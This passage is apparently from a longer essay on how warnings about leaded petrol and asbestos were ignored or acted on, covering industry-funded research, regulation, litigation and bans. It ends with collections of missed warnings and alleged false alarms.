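The 134 men in the first two groups had been exposed for at most about two years. The researchers looked for signs that doctors already associated with lead poisoning, such as weak muscles and discoloured gums, and found little except some damaged red blood cells. They examined no children. The committee judged the danger in the street from a test by the Ethyl Corporation. In that test, 70% of the lead was missing from the exhaust, and the company concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. A new engine may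 retain lead for a while, but it can't keep accumulating it for years.

In January 1926, after seven months, the committee reported that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban at present. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to keep investigating. The Public Health Service left further research to the industry, and sales resumed that year.

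According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, the Ethyl Corporation quickly adopted the committee's advice on handling the concentrated additive in order to forestall legislation, while nobody did anything about the danger to the public. The makers, the chemical and the year were the same in both cases. But the dead workers were identifiable, the cause was obvious, and better machinery and stricter rules could protect the other workers, whereas the public's exposure had no identifiable victims and ending it would have meant giving up the product. As with thalidomide, companies acted on the harm they could no longer dispute. That harm also cost less to prevent, so its visibility may not be the only reason they acted.

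### What else officials could have done

The officials had a respectable defence. Cumming told the conference that federal law gave the Public Health Service no authority over the additive, even if it proved harmful. After more than two years of sales, nobody had identified a motorist or pedestrian poisoned by exhaust. Geologists expected American oil to run short within decades, and more efficient engines would make the supply last longer. Most of the health experts at the conference thought it unfair to ban a product without proof. Gregory Howard (2011), reviewing *The Polluters*, a history of chemical pollution, describes many of the scientists who enabled the pollution as intelligent and often well-meaning.

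But the companies had misled those officials about the alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could reduce knocking, though three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene did too. Kovarik found a letter from September 1925 in which Frank Howard rated Standard Oil's own benzene blend as equal or superior to leaded petrol. Adding 10–20% alcohol gave the same protection against knocking, and drivers in Europe and Latin America already used such blends.

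Kovarik is right that the companies knew of alternatives, though none was an easy replacement. Benzene is poisonous and can cause leukaemia. Alcohol was scarce during Prohibition, and even a 10% blend would have needed 600 million gallons of it a year. That figure is based on Midgley's 1923 calculation that a fifth of the petrol market, at a profit of 3 cents a gallon, would bring in $36 million a year, which implies a total market of 6 billion gallons.

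But the country did not need that much alcohol in 1926, because most cars ran well enough on ordinary petrol. Giving up lead would never be cheaper than it was then, when sales had already stopped and car makers had not yet designed engines that depended on it.

Even careful officials might have allowed sales to resume. Dropping the follow-up studies is much harder to defend, because the officials' own committee had told them what it could not find out in seven months. In 1958 the makers asked to put more lead in each gallon. A new committee agreed, but regretted that nobody had carried out the studies the earlier committee had recommended.

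### One laboratory

For the next forty years, most of what Americans knew about lead and health came from Robert Kehoe. General Motors hired him in 1924 to look into the illness at its plant. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university.

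Kehoe argued that lead had always been present in food, water and the human body, that the body got rid of lead about as fast as it took it in, and that lead did no harm below a threshold. He based this partly on experiments in which volunteers swallowed or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. He set the threshold at 80 µg/dL for adults, and the general public's exposure seemed to be well below that.

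Kehoe's measurements could mislead people without being fraudulent. He studied mainly adults and looked for recognisable illness, so his methods could not have detected a few lost IQ points in a child. He also treated the amount of lead in ordinary people as natural, although industrial pollution had already reached nearly everyone he could have measured. Independent laboratories would probably have asked different questions, but there were hardly any. In 1943 Randolph Byers, a doctor in Boston, reported behavioural problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. The lead industry offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue.

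Kehoe had also told the 1925 conference that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would immediately stop selling leaded petrol. Until then, he argued, nobody should abandon such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Henderson instead wanted no sales until the makers had proved the additive harmless.

Kehoe's offer let the companies keep their profits until somebody proved lead harmful, while the public bore the risk of exposure. Under such a rule, a product that takes forty years to prove harmful stays on sale for forty years, and the company has no reason to hurry its own laboratory's research.

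The industry had a good objection to Henderson's rule too. J. F. Cole, a lead industry scientist, wrote in 1975 that nobody can be certain a substance has no ill effects, and that society would suffer immeasurably if it restricted everything in doubt. But the government could have taken a third course, permitting sales while independent scientists tracked lead in people's blood and in the air. The 1926 committee recommended something close to this.

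### Meteorites and milk teeth

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, which builds up as uranium decays. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he developed exceptionally clean methods, which let him tell how much lead was natural.

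Patterson published the result in 1965. By Nriagu's account, he put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while American cities had more than 1 microgram, about 2,000 times as much. He estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. The lead levels in Kehoe's "normal" people were therefore typical but not natural, and could not be assumed harmless just because everybody had them.

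Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He thought it badly wrong but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at the same Senate hearings in 1966, where Patterson said that health agencies had violated their duty by working with the industry to decide whether lead was dangerous. He lost research funding, and members of the university's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later measurements in Arctic ice and deep-sea mud confirmed his findings.

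Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not that it was harming them. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied children, tested for harm by measuring the lead in their milk teeth. Teeth store lead for years, while blood mostly reflects the lead of recent weeks. He and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren and compared the children with high and low lead levels. In results published in 1979, the high-lead group scored four to five IQ points lower on average and did worse in class, though none of the children had obvious lead poisoning.

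Poor families often live near heavy traffic or in houses with old lead paint, and their children may do worse at school for other reasons. Needleman adjusted for such differences, but critics could reasonably ask whether he had adjusted enough. Some accused him of manipulating his data. Government scientists examined his work in the 1980s and upheld it. A law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation suggested a second inquiry, in 1991, which also cleared him.

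Other researchers settled the scientific question by repeating the work in several countries. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005) pooled their results and found lower IQ even among children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, with no sign of a safe threshold. American health authorities lowered the level they considered excessive in a child from 60 µg/dL before 1970 to 10 in 1991. It is now 3.5, which marks the most exposed 2.5% of young children and is not a safe level.

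### How the lead came out

The Clean Air Act of 1970 did more than any other law to remove lead from petrol, though it was about other pollutants. It required cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors planned to meet this requirement with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol and sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now needed petrol without lead. From 1975 most new American cars had converters, and filling stations installed unleaded pumps.

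Millions of older cars still used leaded petrol, and the EPA had to justify limiting the lead in their fuel on health grounds. It proposed a limit in 1972, arguing that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official in charge had difficulty finding scientists willing to support the limit publicly. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won in 1974, but in 1976, 51 years after the conference, the full appeals court rejected Kehoe's rule and held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm.

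A national health survey then found that the average blood lead of Americans fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell. The EPA used this evidence in a cost-benefit analysis in 1985. It estimated that removing nearly all the remaining lead would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of petrol sold. It valued the benefits at nearly $2 billion without counting heart disease, and at almost $8 billion with it. The agency also estimated that heart disease caused by lead had been killing up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-down, according to Type Investigations (2000).

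The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit dropped from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Kovarik reports that average blood lead in young children fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, when the United States banned the last leaded petrol for road use.

Other countries took longer. Innospec, which made the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery.

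Judged on whether precautions were adequate, the response to leaded fuel failed badly. The phase-down prevented a great deal of later harm at little cost, which makes the delay harder to excuse, because refiners had known other ways to raise octane (a fuel's resistance to knocking) for decades.

### Counting the harm

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average.

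A loss that size is hard to notice in one person but has a large effect across a population. If IQ scores average 100 with the usual spread, about 2.3% of people score below 70, the level below which doctors may diagnose an intellectual disability. If everyone loses five points, that share more than doubles, to about 4.8%.

McFarland and colleagues started with blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead between 1940 and 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used. They then multiplied the number of people at each level of exposure by the IQ loss that the pooled analysis implied. The figures for many of the worst-affected people therefore come from a statistical model rather than blood tests. The total also includes IQ loss from lead in paint and pipes. *Childhood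 Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* overstates petrol's share by attributing the whole loss to it, though petrol was the main source for most of those years.

Estimates of deaths are much less certain. They cover heart disease and strokes caused by lead from every source worldwide, including batteries, paint and cookware as well as what petrol left behind in soil and bones:

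- *Chronic lead exposure and burden of cardiovascular disease during 1990–2019* gives 850,000 deaths in 2019, with a range of 520,000 to 1.21 million.
- Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, whose study Pure Earth's *Summary of Findings* (2023) describes, put the toll for the same year at 5.5 million, at least 90% of it in low- and middle-income countries.
- *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* gives 1.48 million for 2021, with a range that runs from below zero to 3.08 million.
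- The latest estimate, from the University of Washington's health statistics institute, is 3.5 million for 2023, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*.

The first two figures are for the same year, so they differ mostly because of method. The lower one counts only deaths caused by lead raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also counted deaths from other damage lead does to the heart and arteries. The range that extends below zero means the researchers who reported it could not rule out that lead caused no such deaths. A century after leaded fuel came into use, scientists' estimates of how many people lead kills still differ several-fold, so the public could never have learned of the danger from deaths in time.

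### Still in the air

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. The standard grade contains up to 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, about as much as American road petrol in 1973. In 2023 the EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its final plan to end them in July 2026, with a target of 2030 for most of the country and 2032 for Alaska. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA must first compare three candidate fuels and has set no detailed schedule for the national changeover. A few days before the release, the FAA's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive, according to Ryan's *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*.

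Some of the obstacles to unleaded aviation fuel are real. No maker of the new fuels supports mixing its product with a rival's in the same tank, so a pilot could land at an airport that sells only a rival's fuel. Each aircraft needs new paperwork, and some may need engine changes. Alaska relies heavily on small aircraft, and the Government Accountability Office is asking pilots there about supply and costs, as Ryan reports in *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas* (2026).

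Offering an alternative has not been enough to replace leaded aviation fuel. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that one city airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, even though it also offered unleaded fuel. That much leaded fuel could contain about two tonnes of lead.

Pilots' wish to stay alive may even slow the switch to unleaded fuel. Severe knocking can destroy an engine in flight, so pilots have good reason to distrust an unfamiliar fuel. The lead, meanwhile, mostly harms other people, who cannot trace a lost IQ point to a particular aircraft.

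## Asbestos: long delay between exposure and death

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is very rare in people who have never breathed asbestos, so it is much easier to trace to its cause than a lost IQ point. By 1930 British officials knew that asbestos scarred the lungs of most long-serving workers, and by 1964 most experts accepted that it also caused mesothelioma. Even so, world production more than doubled between 1960 and the late 1970s, when it peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes a year. Companies still mine roughly a million tonnes a year.

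### What the fibres do

Asbestos is a group of six minerals with strong, flexible fibres that resist heat and acid. Manufacturers mostly used chrysotile (white asbestos), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). The fibres keep splitting lengthwise into thinner ones, which float in the air and reach the deepest parts of the lungs. The body can't dissolve them easily, and many stay there for life.

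In asbestosis, scar tissue grows wherever the fibres settle and gradually replaces the air sacs. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, explained why workers noticed it so late. The lungs have spare capacity, so a worker feels well until the scars have used it up, and then often blames the cough or breathlessness on something trivial. After that the disease progresses faster, because each new scar destroys lung tissue that the worker needs.

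Asbestos fibres can cause lung cancer after irritating cells and damaging their DNA for many years. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but together they multiplied it by more than 50, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a history for the European Environment Agency. Most victims had breathed asbestos for ten years or more, and the cancer usually appeared 20–25 years after they started. Mesothelioma can follow just a few months of exposure. It takes about 40 years on average to appear, and then usually kills within a year.

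### What a 30-year delay does to the evidence

Suppose that asbestos use grows by 5% a year, roughly the rate at which world production grew between 1950 and its peak, and that each year's use kills people 30 years later. Over 30 years, use grows to 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, times its starting level, so this year's deaths are only 23% of the number that this year's use will eventually cause. If everyone stopped using asbestos tomorrow, yearly deaths would still rise for 30 years, to 4.3 times their current level. For every person asbestos had killed by the time use stopped, another 3.3 would already have breathed in the fibres that would later kill them.

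The three-week delay between Covid infection and death could hide a large increase in infections, but a city that reacted too late in March 2020 knew it by April. Asbestos can take decades to kill, so a government that misjudged the danger in 1950 might not have found out until 1980.

The delay between exposure and death ranges from about 20 to 50 years, and factories became less dusty over time. Cleaner air was good for workers, but it created what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If a factory installed better ventilation in 1931, nobody could tell whether the new conditions caused lung cancer until the early 1950s, or mesothelioma until about 1971. When evidence of harm from the old conditions emerged, managers could truthfully reply that the air was now much cleaner, and nobody could yet prove that it wasn't clean enough.

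The delay also means that workers don't see many of their colleagues fall ill. In several British factories around 1930, 62% of asbestos workers had been in the industry for less than five years and only 12% for ten years or more, so many would fall ill only after they had left. Survivors were easier to see than those who had died. When David Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union safety adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party after 20 or 30 years in the factory.

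Even a company that expects to pay for the harm has little reason to hurry. If it can earn 8% a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about $99,000 today to pay $1 million of compensation in 30 years. The managers who make the decision will probably have retired by then.

### From the first warning to the first rules

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the danger of asbestos dust in the official report for 1898. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that breathing it in any quantity had proved harmful, "as might have been expected".

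In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old patient who had died with badly scarred lungs. The man had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos factory, where machines combed out the fibres. The patient had said that ten people worked there when he started and he was the only one still alive. Murray added that factories reportedly now took considerable trouble to keep down the dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, but the report had little effect.

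British inspectors looked again in 1917 and found too little evidence to act. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers around 1918. Insurers would lose money if workers they covered died young, so they acted without waiting for the proof that officials wanted.

The British government finally investigated in 1928, after a doctor in Glasgow reported an asbestos worker with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis or other dust to explain them. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 workers who had breathed almost pure asbestos, while Charles Price, an engineer, studied ways to remove the dust. Merewether took each worker's job and medical history, examined their chest, and sent about a third of them for X-rays. He deliberately chose more long-serving workers than a random sample would have contained:

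| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

After a correction for the overrepresentation of long-serving workers, a little under one in eight had the disease. The true share must have been higher, because all but one of the people Merewether examined were still at work, and his count excluded those who had left because of illness.

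In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations, along with medical checks and compensation for asbestosis. The rules covered only certain factory processes, so they did not protect the builders, shipyard workers and pipe insulators who cut and fitted the finished products.

The dust standard was also too loose. Merewether had concluded that dust needed to fall below the level in spinning rooms, where asbestosis took longer to develop but was common after about 15 years. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) describes how a committee of inspectors and company representatives instead used the spinning-room level as its standard, and recommended action only where the air was dustier. Enforcement was weak too, with only two prosecutions by 1968.

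Bartrip gives the best defence of the officials. Each early warning was a brief passage in a very long report, so the warnings look more damning in a list than they would have at the time. The 1899 warning took up less than six lines of 536 pages. The industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis. Once the inspectors investigated, they had rules ready within three years. Even Thomas Legge, the trade unions' medical adviser, praised the ventilation plans.

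This defence is convincing for what officials did in 1898, but less so for 1906, when somebody could have visited one factory and counted the dead. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Bartrip accepts that, with hindsight, the 1931 rules covered too few processes and people and allowed too much dust, but enforcing those rules did not require hindsight.

### Two cancers

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany began compensating victims in 1943. According to *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998), the leading asbestos companies knew by the 1940s that unusually many of their workers were dying of lung cancer.

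In 1953 Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. Three internal investigations had found no sign of lung cancer caused by asbestos, but the company doctor admitted he knew nothing about statistics. Doll found that workers with at least 20 years of exposure had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. These workers had all started by about 1933, before the new rules could have made much difference, so the company could still hope that the danger was over.

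Mesothelioma made that hope harder to defend. In 1960, Chris Wagner, a pathologist in South Africa, and his colleagues reported that all but two of 47 people with the disease had earlier been exposed to asbestos. Many had never worked with it, and some had played on mine waste as children. In London, Molly Newhouse and Hilda Thompson then found 76 cases in the records of one hospital. More than half of these people had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

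Irving Selikoff, a doctor in New York, studied insulation workers, a group the British rules had left out. The manufacturer refused to show him its records, so he used the trade union's. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. The excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, so a shorter study could have made the work look safe.

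Newhouse and Selikoff presented their results at a conference in New York in October 1964, where researchers also presented a study of the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory as a sign that the danger there might be gone. Murray had offered similar reassurance in 1906, and in 1930 Merewether had expected asbestosis to decline greatly within about a decade.

By then the evidence was strong enough to justify banning most uses. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned that estimate and had an interest in a high figure. But each year's exposure goes on killing people for decades, so a 28-year delay is bound to cause many deaths.

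### Why people kept using it

Companies hid some of what they knew. In 1935 a trade magazine asked to publish an article on asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The lawyer agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a company doctor at Johns-Manville's Canadian operation, reported that X-rays showed asbestosis in seven workers who were not yet disabled. He explained that nobody had told them, so that they could "live and work in peace" and the company could benefit from their experience.

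The lead industry had mostly kept control of the science by paying for it, but Smith's patients did not even know their own diagnoses, so however much they wanted to live, they had no reason to look for another job. The economist John Kay calls the asbestos tragedy a cruel trick of nature and argues that it was not fundamentally anyone's fault, though he also criticises the companies' secrecy. The long delay was natural, but that does not excuse a doctor for keeping a diagnosis from a patient.

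Workers who did know the danger often had little choice. Murray's patient, who had spent ten years in the carding room, described it as the riskiest part of the factory. A worker in a town with one large employer might have to choose between a dusty job and no job, and unions had to protect their members' wages as well as their health. Turner Brothers also paid very little when workers died. Its compensation, such as £1 a week for the widow of a man with asbestosis, barely changed for decades after the 1930s.

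Asbestos also saved lives. Theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and a writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. Even if that is right, asbestos now kills as many people in about four days as it could have saved in those fires. This comparison understates the benefits, because asbestos was also used elsewhere, including later in brake linings and boiler insulation. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, called it "ludicrous to outlaw this valuable and often irreplaceable material" in all circumstances, because it could save more lives than it endangered. But many American oil refineries used mineral wool instead in the 1940s and 1950s, and there were substitutes for most other uses by the 1970s. Asbestos stayed cheap partly because its price did not include the cost of the disease.

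The cost of removal also keeps old asbestos in place, even where new asbestos is illegal. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) put the cost of dealing with it at several billion dollars for that year. Careless removal can release more dust than leaving sound material undisturbed, so a building's owner may have a good reason to wait, but builders and firefighters keep coming across the asbestos in the meantime.

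### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and bans

American workers generally could not sue their own employers, because state compensation schemes paid them limited sums instead. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an award to the widow of Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, against the manufacturers whose products he had handled. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits that case with starting the modern era of asbestos litigation. The lawsuits that followed made the companies' old letters public.

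Johns-Manville was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 to deal with asbestos claims. Bill Sells, a former executive, later wrote that research, honest warnings and a serious effort to reduce dust could have saved lives, and probably the shareholders' money too. In Britain, Turner Brothers arranged in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion in claims, about eleven times its peak annual profit, reached in 1965, after adjusting for inflation.

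Liability helped make asbestos unattractive in the United States, where use fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that by the early 1990s, without a general ban in force. But the lawsuits came more than 40 years after Merewether's survey, when most of the victims had already breathed the dust. Tan hopes that liability could deter AI developers before a disaster, but it did not deter the asbestos companies in 1935, decades before they had to pay damages.

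Sweden acted sooner than some other governments, banning crocidolite in 1973. According to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*, a trade union doctor, Anders Englund, used the national cancer register to look up patients' occupations and found clusters of mesothelioma among builders and former workers at a locomotive factory. His 1975 report got wide press coverage and added to the pressure for tighter rules. Despite the disease's long latency, the register let Englund connect patients who had left their jobs long before.

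France banned all asbestos in 1997, with a few temporary exemptions, and Britain's ban took effect in 1999. Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization. It argued that people could use chrysotile asbestos safely under controlled conditions, but the trade judges found no adequate evidence that such controls protected workers. Canada lost its final appeal in 2001 and banned asbestos in 2018.

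In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in 1991. The judges held that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. They calculated that for one group of products, the ban would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives, or roughly $30–40 million per life. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is a fair objection to banning those particular products.

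The judges also criticised the EPA for discounting the benefits from the date when people breathed the dust rather than the later date when they fell ill. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for 41% as much as preventing one today. The long delay therefore weakened the economic case for a ban, even after scientists had settled the medical case.

### Proven and still on sale

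The EPA tried again in March 2024 with a rule banning chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States. By then the country used little of it. Flanagan (2026) estimates in *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) review, that American use of raw asbestos in 2025 was about 50 tonnes, all from stockpiles at plants that make chlorine. Most of those plants must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036. The last permitted import, a gasket used in the disposal of nuclear material, is allowed until the end of 2037.

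Even this rule was in doubt for more than two years. In June 2025 the EPA's new leadership said it would reconsider parts of the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, but the agency abandoned the plan in July. Chemical companies were arguing in court that the ban went too far, and unions, firefighters and health groups that it left out other dangerous uses and types of asbestos.

On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge without ruling on whether the ban was lawful. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring the case. Gelman reports that firefighters had cited data showing that they get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but that the court considered their claim of increased risk too vague. People who may not fall ill for 40 years will find it hard to show a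 court that their injury is imminent.

Flanagan estimates that the world mined 960,000 tonnes in 2025: 310,000 in Russia, 250,000 each in China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 in Brazil. Flanagan's total for 2024 is almost the same, but both are well below the 1.24 million tonnes that USGS (2025) gave for 2023. The drop may not be real, because Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, quotes an unnamed source who says that newer data put Russian output at its usual level. Kazan-Allen campaigns for a worldwide ban and would have welcomed a fall. If Russia still produces the 600,000 tonnes that USGS gave for 2023, the world total is about 1.25 million. Most of the asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia.

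People also continue to die from asbestos. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work, based on estimates for 2016. *Global, regional, and national burden of non-communicable diseases attributable to occupational asbestos* puts the figure at about 239,000 in 2019 (range 180,000 to 299,000), up from 144,000 in 1990. Deaths rose even though the age-adjusted death rate fell by 23%, because the world's population grew and aged. Most of those who died had breathed the dust decades earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how dangerous the industry is now.

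A defender of the will-to-survive argument can point to progress on asbestos. World use has fallen by around three-quarters since its peak, and at least 67 countries have banned or severely restricted it, according to *Lung Cancer Screening in Asbestos-Exposed Populations*. Most of the early bans were in rich countries, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model would predict. A poor family that needs a cheap roof this year may reasonably worry less about a cancer that would appear decades from now.

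But poverty explains only part of the remaining use. Russians are now roughly as rich as Swedes were in 1973, and Russia is the largest producer. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos was unconstitutional, and confirmed the ruling in 2023. The state with the country's only producer then passed a law giving the company five more years, but the five years start only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine, which they had not done by September 2025.

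Scientists no longer dispute that every type of asbestos causes cancer, but the industry and its supporters still argue that workers can handle chrysotile safely. A few countries have repeatedly blocked an international agreement that would require exporters to get an importing country's informed consent before shipping it. China allows up to 0.8 fibres per cubic centimetre of workplace air, at least eight times the limit in the rich countries with which *Disease burden of asbestos-related diseases in China (1990–2023) based on GBD estimates* compares it. The owners and officials who accept such limits rarely work with asbestos themselves.

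## Collections of past warnings: missed, heeded and false

Asbestos and leaded fuel count against the will-to-survive argument and the ozone treaty counts for it, but a handful of histories can't tell us which is typical. Historians tend to write about warnings that became famous. Several researchers have therefore collected cases in bulk. A warning can end in one of four ways:

| | People took adequate precautions | People did not |
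|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Heeded warning | Missed warning |
| The danger was not real | False alarm that people acted on | False alarm that people ignored |

The argument is about real dangers, and the record supports it if people heeded most of the warnings about them. False alarms matter too, because if nearly all warnings were false, ignoring one would usually be reasonable.

### Late lessons

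The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes. The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, in which specialists dated the first warnings, traced how people used or ignored them, and described the costs. The 2013 volume added others, including leaded petrol. Its editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, the doctor who studied American insulation workers.

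The editors were mostly looking for failures. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* counts 20 new cases in the second volume and describes the volume's subject as unheeded danger signals. The European Environment Agency says the project illustrates the damage done by neglecting the precautionary principle, the rule that reasonable grounds for concern can justify action before there is proof. A few chapters, such as those on mobile phones and nanotechnology, cover risks that were still uncertain.

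The European Environment Agency dates the first warnings about radiation to 1896, asbestos to 1898 and CFCs to 1974. How long action took depends on what counts as action:

| Hazard | First warning | First official limit | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and radium | 1896 | 1934 (38 years) | None; medicine still uses radiation |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 (33 years) | 1999 (101 years) |
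| Leaded road fuel, United States | 1922 | 1976, when a court upheld it (54 years) | 1996 (74 years) |
| CFCs, United States | 1974 | 1978, for sprays (4 years) | 1996 (22 years) |

The four gaps differ too much for their average to mean much. The starting dates also depend partly on hindsight, as Bartrip pointed out about the six lines on asbestos in a 536-page report. And a first limit may protect hardly anyone. The sociologist Allan Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?*, recounts that early radiation workers thought a dose was safe if it didn't visibly damage the skin, and the 1934 limit followed that belief. By 1956 an international commission had cut the limit to about a sixth of its 1934 level.

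The history of radiation also follows a pattern seen with leaded fuel. About 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium between 1917 and 1924, shaping their brushes with their tongues. Eighteen had died by 1931, and the practice changed once people knew why. Yet doctors were still treating children's infected tonsils with X-rays in the 1940s, which researchers later found could cause thyroid cancer.

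The collection is more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. The second volume's historical chapters describe ample evidence for acting earlier and companies that resisted doing so. The first volume adds that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to assign. But a set of mostly failures can't show that these conditions cause failure. For example, governments phased out CFCs even though the manufacturers also disputed the science.

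### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation have their own lists. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, starts with a 1959 scare over cranberries and warns that worrying about such headlines may do more harm than the risks themselves.

The editors of the 2001 volume invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, defines a "regulatory false positive" as a case in which authorities suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, but later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

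They began by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, which produced 88 alleged false positives. They then checked each against reviews by international scientific bodies, or by national agencies if there were none, or against published research if there were no official reviews at all. Their full list breaks down like this:

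| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the suspected hazard | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

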